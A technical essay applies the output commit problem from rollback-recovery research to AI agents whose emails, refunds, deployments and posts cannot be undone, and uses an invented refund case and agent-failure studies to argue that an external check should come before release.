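# The output commit problem for AI agents: when to let emails, payments, deployments and posts leave the system

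## What the output commit problem is and why agents have it

In fault-tolerant computing, the output commit problem is deciding when a system may release an output to the outside world. The system may have to return to an earlier state after something goes wrong, but doing so does not undo the messages or payments it has already sent. Engineers who build distributed systems have worked on this problem since the 1980s. AI agents now raise it again because they send emails, move money, deploy software and publish posts, and the tools for rewinding an agent cannot undo any of these actions.

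Long-running programs crash, and starting again from nothing wastes the work already done. So a program periodically saves its state to storage that survives the crash. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and returning to one is a rollback. Rollback is more complicated when several programs exchange messages. Suppose program A sends program B a message, crashes, and returns to a checkpoint from before it sent the message. B now holds a message that, according to A's state, A never sent. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes the remedy, which is to roll B back as well, to a point before the message arrived. Some work is lost, but the two programs agree again.

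This remedy stops working at the edge of the system. The survey gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out. Elnozahy and colleagues treat everything of this kind as one special process, the outside world, which exchanges messages with the system but takes no part in recovery and cannot roll back. For an agent, the outside world is every recipient of its output that it cannot roll back, such as a customer's inbox, a bank or the readers of a web page. An external effect is a change that the agent causes there, such as a delivered email or a completed payment.

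Because the recipient of an output cannot be rolled back, the survey's rule is that the system must first make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. Doing this before sending is called output commit. Suppose a bank's program deducts 100 euros from an account, the cash machine pays out, and the program crashes before saving the deduction. After the rollback, the account shows the full balance, and the customer can withdraw the same 100 euros again. If the program had saved the deduction before the machine paid out, the same crash would have done no harm, because the restored state would include the withdrawal. The survey credits the problem to Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini, who in 1985 also gave a more general test of correct recovery: the system's internal state must agree with what outsiders saw it do before the failure.

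Being sure delays output and slows the system, and Elnozahy and colleagues measure both effects. The delay runs from the moment the system issues an output to the moment it reaches the outside world. The slowdown comes from the extra work of keeping the system's state consistent with what it has sent. A long delay doesn't always mean a large slowdown. A program that queues its output and carries on computing may deliver every message late but lose almost no speed. If it instead stops at each output until a disk write finishes, each message is delayed only briefly, but the repeated stops slow the program more. The balance between delay and slowdown depends largely on how the system logs events between checkpoints.

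All this assumes that faults are fail-stop, meaning that a component stops and the others can detect that it has stopped. The survey expressly excludes all other kinds of failure. A fail-stop component does nothing wrong before it stops, so whatever it sent was correct, and the only danger is that the restored system has no record of sending it.

### What an agent can rewind

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling outside services. A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it lets the model request a function or service and returns the result, which the model uses to decide on the next step. Each request is called a tool call. Database queries and payments are both tool calls, and the form of the request may not show that a payment is much harder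 to reverse.

Several agent products offer checkpoints. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a copy of a file before editing it so the user can rewind if the work goes wrong. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, these checkpoints cover only changes to files, not actions on databases, outside services or deployments. Anthropic also notes that a rewind does not restore a file the agent changed by running a shell command.

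Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, has a similar function. The developer names an earlier request, and the framework restores the session to its state before that request. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* says that the developer must restore any external system the agent changed. It also says that the log keeps the rewound requests but the framework no longer shows them to the model. An agent can therefore make a payment and, after a rewind, have no trace of it in anything it reads. Strom and Yemini's test rules out this mismatch between internal state and visible behaviour. Accordingly, *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the inability of agent checkpoints to undo external effects as a case of the output commit problem.

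*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, explains that such effects often have no literal undo because the agent does not own the things it has changed. The survey found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

Agents don't often do something irreversible, going by the one large count available. Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude judged each call without seeing the rest of the session, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is on files. It is also a share of calls, not jobs. At that rate, a job of 250 calls would contain two irreversible ones on average, and a job in customer service could easily contain hundreds.

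### A refund job with a wrong list

An invented case shows what is at stake. An online shop learns that its checkout has charged some customers twice, and a manager tells an agent to put things right. The agent does the following:

1. It reads the order database and draws up a list of 200 customers with two charges for one order.
2. It refunds one charge to each of them.
3. It emails them to apologise and to say that the money is on its way.
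4. It deploys a fix to the checkout, which now rejects any second charge that looks like a repeat of the first.
5. It posts a public notice that the fault affected 200 customers.

The list is wrong. The shop's developers had replayed some real orders to test the payment system. The resulting test charges moved no money, but they are stored in the same database as the real ones, and the agent mistook them for real charges. For 60 of the 200 customers, the second charge was only a test, so they paid once and have now had that payment refunded. Four hours later, an engineer reads the list and recognises the test charges.

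Nothing crashed in those four hours, and every tool call returned a normal result. This was a silent error, meaning a wrong result or decision that raises no error signal. Its detection latency, the time from the error to its discovery, was four hours. More careful saving would not have helped. The agent could have followed the classical rule exactly and saved a perfect checkpoint before every refund, and the checkpoint would still have contained the wrong list. An agent's stored item can be intact and still be wrong (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*), and such errors are often discovered long after they enter.

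Only the first of the five steps can be fully undone. If the database query only read data, it changed nothing outside the agent, so the shop can return the agent to the point before the query and have it draw up a new list.

The shop can no longer cancel most of the refunds. If it uses Stripe, a large payments company, it has only "a very short window" to cancel a refund by hand (Stripe, *Canceling a refund*). Software is even more restricted. It can cancel a refund only while the refund is waiting for the customer to act, and only certain payment methods ever put a refund in that state (Stripe, *Cancel a refund*). After four hours, the shop will probably have to ask 60 people to pay again. This is compensation, a new action meant to offset the old one, and some of the 60 may well refuse.

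A rollback cannot unsend the emails. The shop can send a correction, but 60 customers have already read an apology for a mistake that the shop did not make with their orders.

The shop can only partly undo the deployment. It owns the servers, so it can put the old checkout code back in minutes. But for four hours the new code turned away some people who wanted to order the same thing twice, and restoring the old code won't bring back those orders. The old code also still has the original fault, so restoring it would expose customers to double charges again. The shop may prefer to correct the new code and leave it running.

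The public notice is perhaps the hardest thing to withdraw. The shop can delete it from its own page in seconds, but people have already read it and other sites have copied the figure of 200.

### Waiting and what it costs

The shop could have made the agent wait. Staging means recording an intended effect inside the system without yet letting it out. The hold is the time the staged effect waits, and the release lets it reach the outside world. During the hold, an email is only a row in a table the shop controls, so deleting the row undoes it completely.

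Some systems for agents already work this way. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that holds an agent's outward-facing actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking the task as a whole. *SafeCommit* (2026) proposes a similar separation, in which releasing an external action is a separate decision rather than the automatic result of the agent's reasoning. In a commercial example, agents can create refunds through Stripe's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connection for AI tools. When an agent acts with a user's own credentials, Stripe provides for a person to approve the refund first, and the request expires if nobody approves it within 24 hours.

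A ten-minute hold would have changed nothing for the shop, because the engineer didn't look at the list for four hours. A five-hour hold would have prevented all 60 wrong refunds, along with the emails and the notice. But it would also have made the 140 people who were owed money wait five hours for it. If the fix had been held too, the faulty checkout would have kept charging customers twice all afternoon.

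This example shows both drawbacks that the survey describes. Each output is delayed by five hours, and the agent's work slows down because its steps depend on one another. The email tells the customer that the money is on its way, which is untrue until the refund has left the system. The agent either waits until then or continues as if the refund had gone through and risks having to redo the later steps.

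In the classical problem, the system can release an output once it has saved what it needs in order to recover, and waiting longer gains nothing. With a silent error, there is no point at which the output becomes safe to release, because saving a wrong list to disk doesn't make it correct. Each extra hour of holding gives somebody a chance to catch a few more errors that surface late, but it also delays every correct action by an hour. The right balance differs from step to step. The public notice could probably have waited until the next morning with little harm, but the checkout fix could not.

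A hold also helps only if the error can be found before the effects leave the system. The engineer found the test charges by reading the list, which would have been possible before any refund was sent. If the first sign had been a customer asking about an unexpected refund, the hold would have delayed that question too, and the shop would have released all the refunds after five hours.

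## How rollback-recovery protocols decide when output may leave

Under the classical rule, an output may leave once the system is guaranteed to be able to recover the state that produced it. One way to guarantee this is to save a complete checkpoint before every output. This is slow for a program that uses a lot of memory or sends a lot of output, so several protocols save less data.

They can do so because most of what a program does follows from what it already has in memory. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a process (a running program) as a series of intervals. Each interval begins with a nondeterministic event, one that the process's earlier state does not determine, such as the arrival of a message or a hardware interrupt. Until the next such event, the process will always do the same thing if it starts from the same state. Sending a message is deterministic, because it follows from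 what the process has already received.

The piecewise deterministic assumption, which the survey takes from Strom and Yemini's 1985 paper, is that the system can identify every nondeterministic event and record enough about it to replay it. This record is called the event's determinant. For a message, it includes the content and its place in the order of arrival. To recover a crashed process, the system loads the process's last checkpoint and replays the recorded events in their original order, which restores the process to its state before the crash.

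This assumption is hard to meet in practice. A program that reads the clock gets a different answer on a second run, so the system has to supply the recorded time during replay. An AI agent would likewise have to record every reply from its language model and reuse it during replay, since the same prompt can produce a different reply the next time. Input from the outside world, such as what a customer types, may not be repeated either, so systems commonly save each input before the program processes it.

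Checkpoints and determinants are useful only if they survive the crash. Any place where they do is called stable storage. If the system only has to survive one failure at a time, the memory of another process is enough. If machines restart after crashing, a local disk is enough. If a machine may never come back, the records have to be stored outside that machine, for example in a file system with copies on several machines.

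### Orphans and the domino effect

Suppose a process receives a message, acts on it, sends a message of its own and crashes before the system has saved the first message's determinant. After the restart, the first message may arrive in a different order or not at all, so the process may never resend the second. The second message is an orphan because it depends on an event that the system can't reproduce. A surviving process that received it is an orphan process and has to roll back too.

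If processes save checkpoints whenever it suits them and log nothing, these rollbacks can spread without limit. A small example with three processes, A, B and C, is enough to show it. Each can always return to its starting state, and each saves one later checkpoint:

1. C sends message 1 to B. B receives it and saves a checkpoint.
2. A sends message 2 to C. C receives it and saves a checkpoint.
3. B sends message 3 to A. A receives it and saves a checkpoint.
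4. C sends message 4 to B. B receives it, and C crashes.

C returns to its checkpoint, from before it sent message 4. B has received that message, so B must return to its own checkpoint, from before it sent message 3. A's checkpoint includes receiving message 3, so A can't use it and must go back to the start. Now A has not sent message 2, which C's checkpoint includes receiving, so C goes back to the start as well. C then has not sent message 1, which B's checkpoint includes receiving, so B also goes back to the start. In this domino effect, one crash wipes out all the work of three processes, although each had saved a checkpoint. *Rollback-Recovery*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, contains a longer example with eight messages that also ends back at the start.

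If B had made a payment just after saving its checkpoint, the checkpoint could not guarantee that B would recover the state that led to the payment. A newer checkpoint could not guarantee this either, because whether B can use a checkpoint depends on what A and C have saved. To guarantee recovery, B would have to work out with A and C which of their checkpoints are consistent, and the processes would lose the independence that was this method's main advantage.

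Logging stops the rollback from spreading. If C's determinants are on stable storage, C can replay its inputs after the crash and reach the point where it sent message 4. B's state is then still valid, so B does not have to roll back.

The survey gives an exact condition for avoiding orphans. For an event e, Depend(e) is the set of processes whose state depends on e, and Log(e) is the set of processes that hold a copy of its determinant in ordinary memory. Stable(e) is true if the determinant is on stable storage. No crash can create an orphan if, for every event e:

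¬Stable(e) ⇒ Depend(e) ⊆ Log(e)

If an event's determinant is not yet on stable storage, every process that depends on the event must have its own copy. Any process that survives a crash can then help the others reproduce the events its state depends on.

### Output commit under each protocol

**Coordinated checkpointing** avoids the domino effect by making the processes save their states together. One process, the coordinator, saves its state and tells the others to do the same. Each of them stops, clears any messages still in transit, saves a tentative checkpoint and replies. When all have replied, the coordinator tells them to make the checkpoints permanent. A process with an output to send has to wait for this whole procedure, because the last joint checkpoint does not include its recent work. A variant involves only the processes that have communicated with the coordinator, directly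 or through others, since the last checkpoint. Each of these still has to save its state for an output that only one of them is sending.

In the strictest form of **pessimistic logging**, a process writes each event's determinant to stable storage before the event can affect anything, so Depend(e) is empty for every event not yet on stable storage. The process can then send an output without saving anything more or coordinating with other processes. However, it has to wait for a write at every event, including the many that never lead to an output. A relaxed form lets a process act on a message first and log it later, as long as it does so before communicating with another process or the outside world. The process can then save several determinants in one write, but an output may have to wait for that write.

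**Optimistic logging** lets the process carry on while the system writes determinants in the background, on the assumption that the writing will usually finish before anything fails. The process runs faster, but the determinants behind an output may still be in the memory of several machines when it wants to send. The survey illustrates this with three processes, which have received the following messages:

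- P0 has received m0, m4 and m7.
- P1 has received m1, m3 and m6.
- P2 has received m2 and m5.

P2 sent m6 to P1 after receiving m5, and P1 sent m7 to P0 after receiving m6. P0 is about to send an output. If P2 crashes before it has logged m5, m6 becomes an orphan, P1 has to undo its receipt, and P0 has to undo the receipt of m7. Any output P0 had already sent would then come from a state the system could no longer recover. So P0 must first log m4 and m7 and request that P2 log m2 and m5. It doesn't need P1 to log anything, apparently because P1 saved a checkpoint after m6 arrived.

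P0 can only do this if it has a record of which events its state depends on. *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a patent on Strom and Yemini's method, describes how to keep one. Every process maintains a dependency vector, a list with one entry per process, and attaches it to each message it sends. The receiver compares the attached list with its own and keeps the higher number for each entry. A second list, the log vector, tracks how far each process has logged. An output can leave once every entry in the log vector is at least as high as the matching entry in the output's dependency vector.

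In the survey's example, if the entries count messages, P0's dependency vector is (3, 3, 2). If messages already covered by a checkpoint count as saved, the log vector is (1, 3, 0). The vectors differ by two messages at P0 and two at P2, which are the four messages named in the survey.

In the patent's version, processes log in the background and periodically report their progress, so P0 doesn't have to ask anyone. The output waits until the reports show that everything it depends on is safe. How long that takes depends on how often processes write their logs and how quickly the reports reach the sender, but the wait ends as long as the processes keep logging. *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing* proves that there is always a single most recent state that the whole system can recover, and that this state never moves backwards. Once it includes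 the state that produced an output, no later crash can undo that state.

The patent also lets the system send output early to a recipient, such as a database, that can start processing a request but wait for a final signal before making the result permanent. The system later signals the database to commit or abort. If the output turns out to be an orphan, the database has only wasted some work. A printer can't undo what it has printed, so its output has to wait.

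**Causal logging** gives every process its own copy of the determinants it depends on. When a process sends a message, it attaches the determinants that are not yet on stable storage, and the receiver stores them before acting on the message. When P0 has an output to send, it already holds the determinants for m2 and m5, because they arrived at P1 with m6 and then at P0 with m7. P0 writes them to stable storage along with its own, then sends the output without contacting other processes.

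Attaching everything to every message would add a lot of overhead, so Manetho, an early causal logging system, sends only what has changed since the last exchange between the same two processes. A family of related protocols goes further for systems that have to survive only f failures at once. Once f + 1 machines have a determinant in memory, it is safe, and the processes can stop passing it on. As long as f is smaller than the number of processes, these protocols need stable storage only for checkpoints. Causal logging complicates recovery, because a restarted process has to collect its own history from the others.

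### Which protocol releases output fastest

A draft of the survey by Elnozahy and colleagues ranks the protocols by how fast they commit output. The published version instead states whether the sender can decide alone or needs global coordination, which largely explains the draft's ranking.

| Protocol | What the system still has to save before an output | Who has to act | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
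| Pessimistic logging | Nothing, in the strict form | The sender alone | Fastest |
| Causal logging | Determinants that the sender already holds | The sender alone | Fast |
| Optimistic logging | Determinants in the memory of several processes | The sender and the processes it depends on | Slow |
| Coordinated checkpointing | The states of all processes taking part | All of them | Very slow |
| Uncoordinated checkpointing | No checkpoint of the sender's own is enough | Nobody can do it alone | Not possible |

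The draft also puts communication-induced checkpointing among the very slow methods. In this method, a process must save extra checkpoints when information attached to ordinary messages indicates that its existing ones might become useless. This prevents the domino effect, but an output still needs global coordination.

Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel (1994), in *On the Use and Implementation of Message Logging*, measured some of these delays on a network of 16 workstations. Manetho took 0.05 seconds to commit an output, however many processes were involved. Optimistic logging took 0.02 seconds plus 0.038 seconds per participating machine and 1.3 seconds per megabyte of log, or about three quarters of a second with all 16 machines and a tenth of a megabyte to write. Coordinated checkpointing took 1.21 seconds plus 1.3 seconds per megabyte of saved state, or about 14 seconds for a 10-megabyte checkpoint.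 The machines had 20-megahertz processors, so the absolute times are long out of date, but the way the delay grows should carry over. It grows with the amount of saved state under coordinated checkpointing and with the number of machines and the size of the log under optimistic logging, while in Manetho it stays constant.

Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel also shortened the delay. Earlier logging systems wrote both the content and the order of messages to disk before releasing an output. Logging only the order is enough, because the system can recover the content from the sender's log or have the sender regenerate it during replay.

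A protocol that commits output quickly can still slow programs down the rest of the time. When nothing failed and no output had to leave, logging generally slowed programs more than coordinated checkpointing did. One message-heavy program that solved a large system of equations ran 2.0% longer with a coordinated checkpoint every two minutes, 5.6% longer under Manetho, and 4.1% and 9.8% longer under the two versions of optimistic logging. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel therefore recommended logging for programs that interact a lot with the outside world and coordinated checkpointing for the rest. They did not test pessimistic logging because they considered its overhead too high without special hardware. Yet according to the survey, every commercial system that logged messages used pessimistic logging, because it makes recovery simple.

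### Letting the program run while its output waits

Under any of these protocols, the system can buffer output so that the program doesn't have to stop. Two later systems did this for ordinary applications without modifying them.

*Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) applied the idea to writing files. Normally, a program that saves a file either waits until the data is on the disk, which is safe but slow, or continues at once and risks reporting success for data that a power cut then destroys. Their file system, xsyncfs, lets the program continue at once but holds back its output to the screen or network until the data is on the disk. If the program passes information to another program on the same computer, that program's output has to wait as well. Nightingale and colleagues call this external synchrony, because an outside observer can't tell it from a system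 that waits for every write. They point out the link to output commit themselves.

Xsyncfs starts writing as soon as an output depends on an unsaved change. Otherwise, it collects changes for up to five seconds and writes them together for efficiency.

To test the guarantee, Nightingale and colleagues had a computer write data continuously and send a message to a second computer after each write. They then cut the power and compared the disk with the messages received. Xsyncfs lost no data that it had reported as written, but ext3, a standard Linux file system, did unless it both waited for each write and forced the drive to empty its own cache.

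On a test that created, changed and deleted thousands of small files, xsyncfs came within 7% of the speed of ext3 running without waiting, and was over a hundred times faster than ext3 in the mode that survived the power cut. On a web server test, the traffic it handled was within 8% of what ext3 handled without waiting. It added at most 33 milliseconds to the average request, which is below the 50 milliseconds usually given as the shortest delay that people notice.

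Remus protects a whole machine rather than its files. Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues (2008), in *Remus*, run the software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state another program can copy. Up to 40 times a second, Remus does the following:

1. It pauses the virtual machine briefly, copies everything that has changed since the last checkpoint into a buffer, and lets the machine continue.
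2. It sends the changes to a backup computer.
3. The backup confirms that it has received all of them.
4. Remus releases the network messages that the virtual machine produced before the pause.

If the main computer fails, the backup starts from the last complete checkpoint. Remus doesn't replay anything, so it doesn't need the piecewise deterministic assumption. The software may behave differently after the switch than it did just before the failure, but nobody outside has seen the earlier behavior because the messages it produced were still in the buffer. Losing those messages does little harm, since network software already has to cope with lost messages. Cully and colleagues cut the connection twice at each of the four stages, and the backup took over every time after about a second.

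Remus slows programs much more than xsyncfs does. Compiling the Linux kernel took 31% longer with 10 checkpoints a second, 52% longer with 20, 80% longer with 30 and 103% longer with 40. A web server test ran at slightly more than a quarter of its normal speed. Cully and colleagues attribute most of that slowdown to output waiting in the buffer. The server changed its memory so quickly that Remus managed only about 23 checkpoints a second when set to 40, and each reply had to wait for the next checkpoint to finish. A result counts in this test only if nearly all replies arrive within fixed time limits, so delays of tens of milliseconds reduced the score sharply. Buffering lets the program keep running, but a customer or another program that needs the reply before taking the next step still has to wait.

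### What the guarantee covers

Every method that allows output commit guarantees that, after a failure of the kind it covers, the system can recover a state that agrees with what it has sent. None checks whether the message was right. If the shop's agent had crashed just after sending a wrong refund, recovery under pessimistic logging would have replayed the saved database results and model replies and brought the agent back to the same wrong list.

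Cully and colleagues say that Remus does not try to recover from software errors and will copy them to the backup. The same is true of any fault that corrupts the state before the system saves it.

Nightingale and colleagues built xsyncfs on their earlier system, Speculator, and contrast the two. Xsyncfs releases output once the data it depends on is durable, whereas Speculator releases it once the assumption it depends on has proved correct. Under Speculator, a program that needs an answer from a remote file server continues with a predicted answer while its output waits. If the real answer matches, the output is released. If not, the program returns to a checkpoint and tries again. This works because the server's answer is already on its way and will show whether the prediction was right, but no such answer was coming for the agent's list of 200 customers.

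## What changes when the fault is a wrong decision

Output commit lets an agent recover the exact state from which it sent a wrong refund or email. Saving that state can do harm, because every later recovery starts from the same wrong decision.

*Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) shows when saving helps and when it hurts. It distinguishes stop failures, which are essentially the fail-stop faults of the classical theory, from propagation failures. In a propagation failure, a bug puts the program into a state it should never have reached. The program keeps running for a while and may save the bad state or pass it to other programs before it crashes. The paper gives one rule for surviving stop failures, Save-work, and another for surviving propagation failures, Lose-work.

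### Save-work and Lose-work

Save-work restates the classical condition. Suppose a program flips a coin and shows heads, then crashes, restarts from a state before the flip, flips again and shows tails. Either result alone would have been correct, but no correct run shows both. Save-work prevents this by requiring a process to save its state after any nondeterministic event that can influence an output or a later save, and no later than that output or save. Logging the event's result also works. Coordinated checkpointing, optimistic logging and Manetho all follow this rule. Save-work still allows a recovered program to repeat an output, which is fine for text on a screen but not for a refund.

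Lose-work forbids saving on a dangerous path, a stretch of execution from which the program can't be relied on to avoid a crash. Lowell and colleagues trace the path backwards from the crash. A step is on the path if every possible next step leads to the crash, or if only some do but which one happens depends on a fixed event, one likely to turn out the same way after a restart, such as what the user types or how full the disk is. A step is not on the path if the next step depends on a transient event, such as the order in which messages arrive, and at least one outcome avoids the crash. No real program can be sure of following this rule, because it would have to know its future crashes.

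The two rules can contradict each other. Lowell and colleagues draw a timeline in which they do, and with a concrete bug filled in, it runs like this:

1. Two messages reach a program in an unlucky order. This is a transient event.
2. Because of that order, the program overwrites a memory address it will need later.
3. It shows the user a correct result.
4. It uses the damaged address and crashes.

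Save-work requires a save between steps 1 and 3, so that the program can't later contradict the result it has shown. Lose-work forbids a save between steps 1 and 4. If the program saves there, it will crash again after every restart. If it doesn't, it restarts from a point before step 1. The messages may then arrive in an order that avoids the crash, but the program may show a different result from the one the user has already seen.

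The shop's agent fits this timeline, with the engineer's discovery in place of the crash. The transient event is the model's reply that lists 200 customers, and the outputs are the refunds. Save-work requires the shop to save the reply before the first refund leaves, but four hours later the shop wants to discard that reply. If the agent goes back and draws up a new list, its state no longer matches the refunds that 60 customers already have. Keeping old checkpoints next to new ones doesn't remove this conflict, because those refunds have already left.

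### How often the rules conflict

Save-work on its own added little overhead. Lowell and colleagues tried seven protocols on four programs: a text editor, a chip-design tool, a multiplayer game and a physics simulation spread over four machines. When they saved to memory that survives crashes, the best protocol for each program slowed it by 0 to 12%. Saving to disk added more overhead. The editor slowed by 12% and the design tool by 27%, and the simulation took about three and a half times as long.

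To measure the conflict with Lose-work, Lowell and colleagues planted bugs in the nvi editor and in Postgres, a large database program. They used seven types of fault, including deleted lines of code, off-by-one errors and flipped bits in memory, and collected about 50 crashes of each type. The recovery system saved the program's state just before every output. In 37% of nvi's crashes and 33% of Postgres's, it saved the state at least once after the bug took effect and before the crash. They then switched the bug off, restarted the program from its last save and let it continue. The program recovered if, and only if, no save had come after the bug took effect.

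Lowell and colleagues' best-known figure, that the rules conflict in more than 90% of application faults, combines their experimental result with data from earlier studies. Some bugs don't depend on any transient event. Their dangerous path reaches back to the program's starting state, which is always available to return to, so the program breaks Lose-work whatever else it saves. Earlier research on Apache, GNOME and MySQL had found that only 5 to 15% of bugs did depend on a transient event. Recovery is therefore possible in at most 65% of 15%, or about 10%, of application crashes. The 65% comes from the experiment, but using the 15% assumes that nvi and Postgres have the same mix of bugs as those three programs, which Lowell and colleagues concede is questionable.

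Recovery failed much less often when the faults were planted in the operating system. It failed after 15% of those crashes for nvi and 3% for Postgres, because many of the faults stopped the machine before they reached the program's data.

All these figures concern programs that crash. The theory assumes that a program detects its fault and stops before showing a wrong result. In 7 to 9% of the runs with planted application bugs, the program instead finished with wrong output and nothing triggered a recovery, which is also how the shop's agent fails.

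### Rerunning a model and replaying it

Whether rolling back an agent corrects a wrong decision depends on whether the system then replays the recorded model replies or reruns the agent with new model calls.

Debugging and recovery tools use replay to reach an earlier point. When a request matches one in the log, the runtime in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) returns the recorded reply, and it calls the model only if the request has changed. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns recorded replies and tool results up to the chosen checkpoint, restores the files, and then makes a live model call. Both therefore repeat any wrong decision in the part they replay.

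Replay can also miss things that the log doesn't contain. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, without calling a model. Only 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were only in printed text, but a match could hide a real difference. In one run, the agent logged in 20 times. One replay produced 20 different login tokens and another produced the same token each time, yet both passed every check. Liu and Lu then added a step that logged out with the latest token. The oldest token still worked in the first replay but not in the second, where a later attempt to write data failed.

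A rerun can differ even when its input is identical. A model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Setting its temperature to zero makes it always pick the most probable token, yet replies from hosted models still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to other people's requests. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects the result because the computer rounds. For example, adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, which changes the rest of the reply. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a blog post about this work, 1,000 identical requests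 to one large model produced 80 different replies, which agreed for the first 102 tokens.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from a small model in 1,000 runs, with a slowdown that *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts at about 61.5%. Another team later cut the slowdown to about 34%. Few users of hosted models have this option, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting. A fully deterministic model would also repeat its wrong decision on every rerun, so a plain restart would no longer give the shop a chance of a different decision.

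That chance is small anyway. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 536 failed web tasks from three multi-agent systems at temperature zero. About 68% of full reruns reproduced the same failure. Replaying the log up to the step where the failure began, then letting the agents continue live, reproduced it 81% of the time. Up to three full reruns solved only 6.9% of the tasks, and at least one of these solutions was a guess. Asked how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, the agents couldn't get the data and gave an estimate of 30% from general knowledge, which happened to be correct. Of 162 reruns of tasks that had succeeded, 85 failed.

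Giving the agent new information helped more than retrying. Luan and colleagues replayed failed runs to a suspicious step and added an instruction about what looked wrong there, which repaired 20% of the failures in a single attempt. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have run into it again. In Lowell and colleagues' terms, many agent errors behave more like fixed events than transient ones.

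### How late agent errors surface

The longer a wrong decision goes unnoticed, the more outputs can leave because of it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,794 annotated coding runs. In the 1,184 that failed, the decisive error, the one that in hindsight determined the failure, typically came early and its symptoms much later. Wang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, cite this study but describe the pattern as applying to the first error across the 1,794 runs. The decisive error need not be the first, and 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one error.

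The median failed run had 27 steps. At the median, the decisive error came at step 7, the run became unrecoverable at about step 12, and the first visible sign, in runs that had one, appeared at about step 16. The median time for recovery within a single run was only one step, so subtracting these medians can mislead. "Unrecoverable" means that the agent never recovered, and nobody tested whether it could have.

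In one of these runs, an agent tried to change into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built a whole website in the wrong folder and found out at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no project there. In 58% of the failed runs, the decisive error was of this kind. The agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it.

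A second model that read the runs as they unfolded did little to shorten the delay. It recognized at most 29% of the runs that were already beyond recovery, and its median warning came no earlier than the point when recovery stopped being possible. All the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the figures may not hold for current models.

Wang and colleagues' own runs were mostly question-answering tasks, annotated by a language model. In the main group of 88, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom followed 5.5 steps later, or after a further 67% of the run's length. But Wang and colleagues define the symptom as the step at which the agents delivered the wrong final output or the run ended. The gap therefore measures how long the error survived, and someone could have noticed it sooner. In 68 of all 95 runs, evidence contradicting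 the error appeared before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven.

These studies rely on someone judging in hindsight where the error entered. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested such judgments by restoring a coding agent to many steps of 47 failed runs and letting it continue repeatedly from each to estimate its chance of success there. For 66% of the "first mistakes" that four AI judges had marked, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. The two newest judges also marked mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

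The early onset still appears under this stricter test. The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the run, usually while the agent was still reading files, and the run was almost certain to fail a median of six steps later. In 30 of the 47 runs, however, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so there is no clear moment from which to count a delay. Throwing work away did help if the agent did it at the right step. Fresh starts succeeded in 39% of trials, compared with an estimated 26% for carrying on. Finding that step took hundreds of trial continuations per run.

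Automatic diagnosis tends to place errors later than they occurred, which makes the delay look shorter than it is. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool for locating the decisive error in coding runs. When the tool chose the wrong step, it chose one that was too late in 81% of cases, by an average of 14.5 steps.

These delays are all measured in steps, whereas a hold lasts minutes or hours. Wang and colleagues give clock time for one run, in which an agent in a simulated company needed information from a colleague, Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns, about 22 minutes, waiting for a reply. At roughly 15 seconds a turn, the nine or ten steps that Zhao and colleagues report between the decisive error and its first visible sign would take two or three minutes.

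Setting the length of a hold by that figure would be a mistake, because a single step can run a test suite for an hour and the step count ends when the agent stops. The shop's agent finished its job without any sign of trouble, and most of the four hours passed afterwards, while nobody was reading the list. The step-based studies don't measure that part of the delay, which depends on when an engineer looks, a customer complains or an accountant compares the books.

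### The revised condition for release

Lowell and colleagues advised programs to check their own data for damage, above all just before saving it. An agent also needs a check before release, and this check has to cover the decision as well as the data. An output should leave only when both of these conditions hold:

1. **The state is recoverable.** Every nondeterministic event that the output depends on, including model replies and tool results, is on stable storage.
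2. **The decision has passed a check.** Something other than the agent's own conclusion, such as a rule, a test, another model or a person, has examined the decision and found no reason to stop the output.

If Causes(o) is the set of nondeterministic events behind an output o, the condition is:

Release(o) ⇒ (Stable(e) for every e in Causes(o)) ∧ Checked(o)

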